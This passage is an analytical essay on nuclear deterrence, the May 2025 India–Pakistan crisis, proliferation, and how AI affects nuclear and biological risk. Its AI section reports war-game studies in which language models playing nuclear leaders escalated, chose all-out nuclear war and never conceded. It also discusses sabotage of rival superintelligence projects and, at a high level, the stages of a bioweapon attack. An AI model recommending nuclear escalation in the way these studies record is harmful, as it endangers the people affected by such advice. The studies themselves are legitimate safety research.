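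The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best single piece of evidence that nuclear weapons discourage war. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air attack on the Soviet missiles partly because he feared nuclear retaliation. But the crisis also counts against that theory, because it would not have happened without nuclear missiles.

The record on crises is mixed. Near the end of the Cold War, Jervis could point to more than 25 years without a severe superpower crisis, unless one counted 1973. The worst confrontations, over Berlin and Cuba, came before both superpowers had large, secure forces, so they are weaker evidence against the theory than they first appear. South Asia is harder to reconcile with the theory. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts six militarised crises between India and Pakistan since both tested weapons in 1998, or roughly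 one every four and a half years. Under the theory, the defender of the status quo should prevail, but in a dispute like the one over Kashmir, both governments can believe they are the defender.

The prediction about arms racing has failed most clearly. The world's warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, by which time both superpowers had been able to retaliate for two decades. Lieber and Press (2021), in *Statecraft Series*, a summary of their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, explain the continued competition by three difficulties:

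- *Reaching stalemate.* Building a force that can survive an attack is much harder than building bombs. The Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing to get one that was secure against the United States.
- *Keeping it.* A rival may find new ways to locate and destroy hidden weapons, so even a state with a secure force goes on improving it. The state may also want to escape stalemate itself by building forces that could win.
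- *Deterring under it.* A state that relies on nuclear threats to stop a stronger conventional army needs forces flexible enough to make limited nuclear use believable. Its opponent then has reason to build weapons that can destroy those forces.

Defenders of the theory usually reply that governments behaved irrationally, because armed services wanted larger budgets and leaders went on thinking in pre-nuclear terms. Much depends on whether a state can lose its second-strike capability. If it can't, most of the 70,300 warheads were a waste. If better sensors and accuracy can erode that capability, as Lieber and Press believe, then much of the arms racing was prudent, although their argument explains better missiles and quieter submarines more easily than so many warheads. Even if the theory is good advice, it is a weak description of the world, because it implies that nearly every nuclear-armed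 government was mistaken for decades.

Lieber and Press call nuclear weapons the most effective instruments of deterrence ever invented, and they do not deny the nuclear peace. They disagree with Jervis about how much else the weapons changed.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The most recent test began on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites, two of them deep in Pakistani Punjab, where India had not attacked since the 1971 war. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, uses satellite images, debris and official statements to reconstruct what followed, but warns that both sides spread a lot of false information.

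Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft on the first day. Both sides then attacked each other with drones for the first time. Pakistan also fired its first conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and India fired its first cruise missiles at Pakistan. Early on 10 May, India hit the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad, a little over a kilometre from the offices of the military division that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. A ceasefire followed that day, after heavy American diplomacy. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

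Clary counts this as only the third case of serious, deadly fighting directly between two nuclear states, after the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. He leaves out the 2020 border brawl between Indian and Chinese troops, in which more than twenty soldiers died, because neither side used firearms.

Supporters of deterrence can point to the restraint shown in the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan. India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first day, no crewed aircraft appears to have entered the other side's airspace, and the governments made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British security think tank BASIC, attributes the end of such crises to "mutual confidence", each side's trust that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation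 and nuclear escalation. A shared fear of nuclear war supports that trust.

But deterrence did not stop India from bombing nuclear-armed Pakistan. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the institute's director listed the conflict among events that challenge the logic of nuclear deterrence. India may have meant the Nur Khan strike as a limited signal, but Pakistani commanders could have read it as the start of an attack on their nuclear command. Clary told Reuters that surviving one such crisis is no reason to risk another, and he expects future crises between the two countries to grow more severe.

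The four days fit the stability–instability paradox better than Jervis's broader theory. Nuclear weapons probably helped keep the war short, but they left room for it to start. A single episode that ended well cannot show how much room they left, because the same decisions might have led to a much worse outcome.

### Monopoly, blocs and guarantees

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Its monopoly gave it little control over events that were not worth a nuclear war. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the United States still had only about fifty bombs. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped Soviet scientists end the monopoly sooner than most American officials had predicted.

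After 1949 the world settled into bipolarity, an order in which two states are far more powerful than the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union had finished the Second World War with the largest armies and economies, so the bomb did not create this order. But nuclear weapons helped keep the two ahead, because building thousands of warheads and the missiles and submarines to carry them cost so much that no other state kept up.

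Nuclear weapons also changed the purpose of alliances. Allies had traditionally added soldiers to each other's armies. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear state promises to use its weapons on behalf of an ally that has none, as the United States does for Germany and Japan. The promise is hard to believe, because the nuclear state would be risking its own cities to protect its ally's. In 1961 President de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris, and France built its own nuclear force.

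To make its promise more convincing, the United States built more weapons than it needed to defend itself and stationed some of them abroad. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that 100 to 120 American bombs remain in Europe. Reassuring allies takes more than deterring an attack on oneself, which is another reason arms racing continued after stalemate.

Security guarantees have become more important since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Finland and Sweden, long known as non-aligned supporters of disarmament, have since joined NATO and drastically changed their nuclear policies, a SIPRI researcher told the German broadcaster DW. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to protect other European states, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

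### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In 1963 Kennedy said that by the 1970s a president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states, but today there are nine. The table shows the date of each state's first test and Kristensen and colleagues' estimate of its warheads at the start of 2026, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | First test | Warheads, early 2026 |
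|---|---|---|
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| Total | | about 12,187 |

Kennedy's forecast was plausible, because many industrial countries had the physicists and the money to build a bomb, and several began programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Security guarantees removed part of the motive for countries such as West Germany and Japan, and a uranium enrichment plant or plutonium reactor is expensive and hard to hide. The United States also put heavy pressure on both friends and enemies not to build nuclear weapons, because it can no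 longer freely coerce an opponent that has its own deterrent.

That pressure is hard to reconcile with the theory of the nuclear revolution. If a few survivable weapons make everyone cautious, existing nuclear powers should have little objection to another state acquiring them. In practice they have objected strongly, most recently when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities.

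Nuclear weapons led to a formal division of states into two classes. The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a nuclear device by the start of 1967, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. No comparable rule limits which states may have railways or electricity, and many states without nuclear weapons resent the division.

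The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from 70,300 to about 12,187, with most of the decline in the 1990s. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, report that the total now falls only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The stockpiles available for military use grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year, to 9,745, though part of that increase comes from a new assessment of Russia's forces. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

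China's nuclear build-up matters most for world order. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, although far fewer warheads. Lieber and Press would expect the build-up, since better sensors make a small force easier to destroy. A desire for more influence could also explain it, and outsiders cannot yet tell how much each motive matters. Whatever the motive, Perry World House doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can work with three.

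### Weapons as a mark of rank

Some governments sought nuclear weapons for reasons other than fear of attack. In October 1946, ministers in London were inclined to drop the idea of a British bomb because of the cost. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and insisted on one with a Union Jack on top of it, according to an official who was there. He had just met his American counterpart and did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked to as he had been.

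Bevin wanted prestige, which meant having others recognise Britain's rank. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* defines a "prestige race" as a contest driven by this motive, and argues that it differs from an arms race in what states buy, when they compete and which states take part. Its main case is the Space Race that followed Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. A government in an arms race wants whatever will defeat or deter its enemy, even if nobody sees it, while a government in a prestige race wants achievements that impress an audience, such as landing people on the Moon, and may compete with friendly states, as Bevin did.

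Most nuclear programmes were probably motivated by both security and prestige. Whether a state publicises its weapons is a rough guide to which mattered more, because a secret weapon brings no prestige. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal, which suggests that it mainly wanted security. Britain and France announced their tests and still treat their forces partly as evidence that they are great powers. Prestige makes nuclear weapons harder to give up, because a treaty that removes a military threat does not restore the status a state loses by disarming.

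### How far AI resembles the bomb

The best evidence for comparing AI to nuclear weapons is how governments behave. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, whose own programme never came close to a weapon. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the United States was well ahead. In both cases secrecy hid the rival's progress, and officials who feared falling behind assumed the worst. AI developers also keep their most advanced work secret, and governments again fear that a rival's lead could be decisive, so they may race even if no rival is ahead.

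The objections to the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons concern the technology. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and analysts can estimate a secretive state's arsenal partly from how much of this material it has produced. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are scarce and only a few firms can make them, so defenders of the analogy think governments could count and control them in a similar way. But training a model does not use up the chips, and a finished model, unlike a warhead, is easy to copy.

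Nuclear tests are also hard to hide. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb within days, showing that the American monopoly had ended. A company, by contrast, can finish training a powerful AI model without any outside sign of what it can do. Published test scores help, but they cover only what a developer chooses to release, and no single score marks when a state has "got" AI.

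Nuclear weapons have in practice one military use, and governments own all of them, whereas AI has thousands of uses, mostly civilian, and private companies lead its development. Drezner, who compares nuclear weapons with the Internet, argues that a technology's effects on world politics depend on its nature and on how far the public sector drives it. On both counts, today's AI is closer to the Internet than to nuclear weapons. Perry World House likewise argues that AI's military effects depend more on how organisations absorb it than on what any one model can do. *Tech-tonic shift*, published in India's World, goes further and finds that although AI differs from every earlier invention, it is unlikely, on current evidence, to change international relations fundamentally.

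Critics of the analogy could also point to deterrence theory. North Korea's 60 warheads can deter a country with 5,000 because a few surviving weapons would do unbearable damage, but a state with a modest AI industry has no comparable way to hold off one with a better industry. If a greater lead in AI always brings further advantage, rivals have no obvious point at which they can safely stop, and the competition that Lieber and Press describe could continue without the stalemate that has so far kept it from ending in a great-power war.

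## How AI affects the risk of nuclear war

AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a nuclear weapon. Deterrence depends on what governments believe about whether an attack is under way, whether their own weapons would survive it, and whether a rival means its threats. AI can change the information behind these beliefs. It could also lower the risk of war, with the best chance of doing so in early warning.

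### Where AI stands in late 2026

No government has said that it lets an AI system launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. Governments keep the details of nuclear command and control secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this work contributes to nuclear decisions.

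The best-known pledge came from Presidents Biden and Xi, who met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also stressed that states should develop military AI prudently. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the American national security adviser called the statement the first of its kind by the two countries. He added that neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

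The pledge on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out the sensors that report an attack, the software that summarises intelligence for a president, and any AI that searches for the other side's missiles. It also does not define human control, so an officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would arguably satisfy it. The pledge is a political declaration with no inspections, and inspections would be difficult because a government could change its software after the inspectors left.

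American policy at the time went somewhat further. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes the Biden administration's position that a human should stay "in the loop" both for informing decisions on nuclear use and for executing them. That policy at least covers the advice a president receives, although a later administration can drop it.

### Early warning and false alarms

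On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He did not report an attack to his superiors. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that a report from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation.

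His suspicion was also statistically sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. Over 100 million days, the system would detect 99 of about 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

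Such a system would be far more reliable than Cold War systems, but an officer who believed its alarms would usually be wrong, because attacks are much rarer than errors. Detecting more attacks would hardly help, because even if the system caught every one, the chance that an alarm was real would still be about 9%. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, as the table shows, and so does knowing whether a crisis is under way. The right-hand column assumes a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that day.

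| How often false alarms occur | Chance that an alarm is real, quiet day | Chance that an alarm is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 0.4% | 78% |
| One day in 100,000 | 9% | 99% |
| One day in a million | 50% | 99.9% |

The figures in the crisis column are probably too high, because false alarms also become more common in a crisis, when both sides move aircraft, put submarines to sea and watch each other more nervously. If false alarms occurred on one day in 100, an alarm would again be real only about 9% of the time.

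AI could lower the risk by reducing false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the optimists' argument that, under time pressure, AI can process far more data than people can. A program that compared satellite images, radar tracks and radio traffic might have noticed that the supposed missiles of 1983 appeared on no other sensor. It might also miss fewer real attacks and detect them earlier, which would give leaders more time to think. A government that trusts its warning system has less reason to keep its forces ready to fire immediately.

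The main technical objection to AI warning systems is the lack of data. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so developers must train these systems on simulations, which rely on assumptions about what an attack looks like. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators mostly fed it information that confirmed their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz report that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

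A very reliable system might also make its operators worse at catching its mistakes, because people tend to trust computers too much, which is called automation bias. Petrov had reasons to doubt his system, which was new. An officer whose system had never been wrong in forty years would find it much harder to doubt an alarm, even though, at a rate of one false alarm in 100,000 days, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

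The usual safeguard is a second sensor of a different kind. If two sensors are each as good as the one above, and their errors are independent, an alarm from both is real more than 99.9% of the time. But if one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, the figure drops to about 91%, and if half do, to about 16%. In November 1979, several American command posts at once saw a massive Soviet attack on their screens, because someone had fed a training program into the computer that served them all. Separate radars showed nothing, and the alarm ended within minutes.

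An AI program that merges data from all the sensors into one assessment could remove this protection, because an error in the program would affect every source at once. An enemy or a terrorist group that wanted to cause a false alarm would also need to deceive only that program. AI seems more likely to make warning safer if it checks each sensor separately and shows officers where the sensors disagree.

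### Advice and time to decide

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less from a submarine near the coast. Officials use much of that time to confirm the attack and reach the president. AI could save some of it by summarising reports and preparing options faster than staff can. However, the time saved could be lost again if each side delegates more to machines to keep pace with the other, which Chaudhry and Klein describe as "artificial escalation". Schwartz and Horowitz compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Unlike the damage from a nuclear exchange, those losses could be reversed, and the market recovered.

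The newest evidence on AI advice comes from experiments with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had more nuclear weapons, and the other had the larger army.

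In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a hidden number, with 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out war. Any nuclear-level choice had a 5–15% chance of an accident that pushed the action up by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

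The paper gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and also as the share with "tactical nuclear use". Payne counts any action numbered 450 or higher as tactical nuclear use, but that includes actions 850 and 950, which are threats against cities, not strikes. The 95% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon.

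All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which an accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely went as far as a limited nuclear strike and won none of its games. When the game ended at a fixed turn, it went that far every time and won 75%. Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. But the deadline games also had more extreme stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would mean the end of the loser's government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

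The scoring also rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated was partly playing the game well. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked simpler questions and got much more cautious answers. They gave eight models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, varying the countries and wording, and repeated each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less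 than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8–22%.

The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might bring the opposite advice. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, and they had no human experts answer the same questions for comparison.

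The language a model works in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state on a single move against an opponent that could not retaliate, so launching always won. When the nuclear state was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. In a further test with an English prompt, it recommended launching in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Because retaliation was impossible, the experiment doesn't test whether these models can be deterred.

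GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, reached 450 or higher in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language Touchent tested. The same model can appear peaceful or dangerous depending on the rules and the wording. These percentages are not estimates of how often a real government would use nuclear weapons, or even of what a model would advise inside a defence ministry, where it would have different instructions and classified documents.

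The experiments show that a model's restraint in one test is weak evidence of restraint in another. A ministry that wants to use such a model would have to test the exact system it plans to install, many times and under time pressure. People can be aggressive in simulations too. In one war game that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, 11–21% of the groups of human players that could hack their opponent's nuclear command chose to launch a nuclear attack. None of the three studies tested whether AI advice would make such players more or less cautious, which is the most important question for policy.

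### Finding hidden missiles

AI could make missiles on trucks and submarines easier to find by searching satellite images, radar data and sonar recordings for small signs that human analysts would miss or find too late.

Suppose a state has ten mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one survives. If better tracking raises the attacker's chance against each launcher to 99%, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 10%. A desperate leader might attack at that level of risk, while few leaders would at 65%.

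Reaching 99% would be very hard, however. The attacker has to find each launcher, track it until the warhead arrives, and hit it. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour. Even with perfect tracking, if each warhead has a 5% chance of malfunctioning, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten launchers survives, unless the attacker aims several warheads at each. Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and most light. AI can extract more information from a faint sonar signal, but only if a sensor picks it up.

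The 65% and 10% figures also assume that the launchers' fates are independent. They probably would not be if the same software identified all ten, because one mistake could affect every target. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying all ten launchers and a 10% chance of missing them all. Each launcher still has a 10% chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one survives drops from 65% to 10%. However, if the attack fails, the attacker faces ten missiles instead of one or two.

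Deception helps the defender if the attacker has not allowed for it. An attacker might measure a 99% success rate in peacetime exercises without knowing how well its software would work against new decoys. If there is a 20% chance that decoys would cut the success rate to 50% in a real war, the chance that at least one launcher survives rises from about 10% to 28%. The attacker cannot test that 20% estimate beforehand, because a sensible defender keeps its best decoys hidden until a war starts.

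This uncertainty should make an attacker cautious, but it does less to reassure the defender, who cannot see how good the attacker's software is and has to plan for the worst. Chaudhry and Klein point out that even imagined surveillance can make a state fear for its missiles. A frightened government might send its launchers out early in a crisis or build more. Building more does help, because with a hundred launchers instead of ten, and the same 99% chance of destruction for each, the chance that at least one survives is 63%. AI tracking therefore threatens small arsenals most and gives their owners a reason to enlarge them, even if the tracking never works as well as they fear.

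### Threats with an automatic trigger

During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after an American strike had killed the Soviet leadership. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to do so.

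Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union safer in one respect, because leaders who believed that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to fire at the first sign of an attack. Perimeter also waited for actual explosions, so a satellite error like the one in 1983 could not have set it off. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service. Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated response system because new weapons leave less and less time to respond, but few other specialists agree.

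A different kind of automatic system could be used to threaten rather than to retaliate. Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out could be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. An automatic launch system might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because its owner could no longer back down.

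Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The threat has three versions. The first is vague. In the second, Putin says Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO disobeys, and he keeps the final decision. In the third, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack, and Western intelligence confirms that the system is on.

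In a survey of 800 members of the public, the automatic threat raised the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the threat that left the decision to Putin. It also made people less willing to defy him. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automatic threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy him was no longer statistically significant.

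The 117 MPs reacted differently. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% with the automatic system and 38.5% without it, which is no real difference, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

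These results give governments only a weak reason to automate. Most of the effect on MPs came from making the nuclear threat explicit, which a leader can do without automation. The scenario also took as given that the system was on and that nobody could override it, which would be the hardest thing to prove in practice. A rival would suspect a hidden off switch and would have no way to check the software for one. Perimeter could not have influenced rivals in this way during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

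An automatic system that responded to warnings, like the one in the experiment, would also have no person to doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did. If false alarms came on one day in 100,000, a system left on for thirty years would have about a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Switching it on only during a crisis would shorten that time, but false alarms are most likely during a crisis.

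### Attacking a rival's AI programme

AI might also lead to nuclear war by becoming a target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers what would happen if one state got close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Its rivals would be in danger whether that state kept control of the AI or lost it, so the paper predicts that they would disable the project rather than wait. It calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States that expect rivals to sabotage a bid for superintelligence should have little to gain from making one.

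*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the means of MAIM as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks. A supporter of MAIM can reply to fears of war that the milder methods might be enough. One precedent is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, even though they were not connected to the internet, without leading Iran to go to war.

*Against racing to AGI* objects that deterrence through sabotage risks military escalation. Developers who expect sabotage will protect their data centres against it. If they succeed, rivals can threaten them only with missile attacks, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, so a missile aimed at a data centre could look like the start of a much larger attack.

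History gives some support to the critics. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. No state has yet bombed the weapons programme of a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and MAIM would require a believable threat of a comparable attack.

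MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A state with secure nuclear forces can wait, because it can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long loses its chance to stop a rival, so any sign of a breakthrough creates pressure to act quickly. Those signs are likely to be poor evidence, because training a model leaves no outside trace comparable to a nuclear test. Governments would be acting on estimates of a secret programme, much as they did during the "missile gap" scare. Even if a state destroys a rival's data centre, a copy of the model may already be elsewhere.

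## How AI affects the risk of biological attack and accident

The main worry about AI in biology is that it could give individuals and small groups abilities that used to require a team of experts. Many people already know how to work in a biology laboratory, whereas only nine governments have nuclear weapons. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak note in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

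Biological risk includes accidents as well as attacks. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) use "biosecurity" for preventing deliberate or unauthorised harm and "biosafety" for preventing accidents in legitimate research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. AI could make laboratory accidents more likely by drawing in inexperienced people or helping existing laboratories create more new organisms, but it could also make them less likely if computer predictions replace some of the riskier experiments. Researchers have studied AI's effect on attacks far more than its effect on accidents.

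### From intention to harm

Successful biological attacks are very rare. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says this is partly because most people do not want to commit terrorism. Those who do seldom have the expertise. An attacker also has to complete several stages, and AI helps with some much more than others.

| Stage | Where AI can help | What remains hard |
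|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explaining and combining published science | Telling a wrong answer from a right one |
| Design | Predicting how a change to a protein or genome will affect it | Confirming that the design works in a living organism |
| Acquisition | Some planning | Getting materials and equipment from suppliers, some of whom check their customers |
| Laboratory work | Advice when an experiment fails | Manual skill, judgement and time |
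| Release | General scientific background | A separate engineering problem that few people have experience of |

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI mostly makes research and planning easier, while the later stages remain physical. In her example, a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of working. Even if AI made one step certain, the chance would rise only to about 1.6%.

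The same multiplication is less reassuring if AI helps a little with every step. Raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 71% would raise the chance of completing all seven from 0.8% to 9%. Olvera's figure is also based on only one attempt at each step. At 50% per attempt, someone who could try each step up to four times would have a 94% chance of passing any one step and a 64% chance of passing all seven, provided they could tell when an attempt had failed.

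Real steps are not independent either. A skilled team that manages one step is likely to manage the next, while a beginner may fail at all of them for the same reason. The calculation therefore probably understates the danger from experts and overstates it from novices. It still gives good reason to doubt that help with planning alone would make an untrained person a serious threat.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

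Two kinds of AI raise different concerns about biological risk. General chatbots answer questions in plain language, so they may enable more people to attempt harm. Biological design tools are trained on proteins or DNA, and they predict how a biological molecule will behave or propose new ones. Most novices could not use these tools well, but experts might use them to produce something more dangerous than what exists in nature.

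AI design tools have advanced quickly. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI models generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, and other researchers found that the working designs were fairly similar to known viruses. Nobody has published a demonstration of a new AI-designed human pathogen that worked in tests. A dangerous pathogen would need several properties at once, including the ability to spread between people and to cause serious disease, and having an unfamiliar genetic sequence does not give it any of them.

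Access to biological AI tools is hard to control. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 of them in 76 countries. Of the leading tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone can download and modify them. The developers of Evo 2, a leading model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training.

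The division between chatbots and design tools is also weakening. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the think tank RAND in which AI agents built on chatbots took the first steps in using design tools. This is still far from producing a design that works, but it could lower the expertise a user needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several such tools across a whole project. If they do this reliably, a less skilled person could reach some of the more dangerous capabilities.

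### What virology tests measure

The most widely cited evidence of AI's biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about why laboratory experiments fail. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55–61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

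These percentages are low partly because the scoring is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true statement and no false one. A person who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get a seven-statement question fully right only 21% of the time, compared with 48% for someone who is 90% accurate. The experts may therefore have judged most statements correctly despite scoring 22%, and a model with twice their score does not know twice as much.

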